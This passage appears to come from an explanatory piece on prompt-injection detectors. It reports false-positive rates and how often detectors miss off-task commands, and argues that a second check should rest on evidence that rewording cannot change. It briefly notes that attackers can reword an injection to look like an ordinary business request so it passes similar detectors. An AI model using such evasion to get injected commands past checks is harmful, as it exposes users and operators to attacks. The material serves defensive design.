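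In Li and colleagues' tests, Deepset and FMOPS, two classifiers trained on the same public dataset, flagged 87.6% and 86.7% of the harmless sentences with three attack words. The similar rates suggest that the classifiers share errors, but the study doesn't report whether they flagged the same sentences.

Different detectors can also miss the same attacks. Liu tested commands for the model to do a harmless but unrelated task, with each detector's threshold set for a 1% false positive rate. PIGuard, which had trained on similar material, caught 93% of them. The next best detector caught 39%, and every other approach caught at most 20%. Adding a second detector of the same kind may therefore catch few additional commands of this type.

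If the system acts only when both checks raise an alarm, an attacker has to fool just one. If either alarm is enough, the attacker has to fool both, and in the example above only one attack in 200 would do that by chance. But attackers choose their wording deliberately, and if both checks look for commands, one rewrite that resembles an ordinary business request may get past both.

The second check therefore works better if it uses evidence the attacker can't change by rewording the text. When a filter flags a new client's invoice as odd, the accounts department can check whether a colleague ordered the work. A better-written invoice might get past the filter, but it wouldn't create an order in the company's records.
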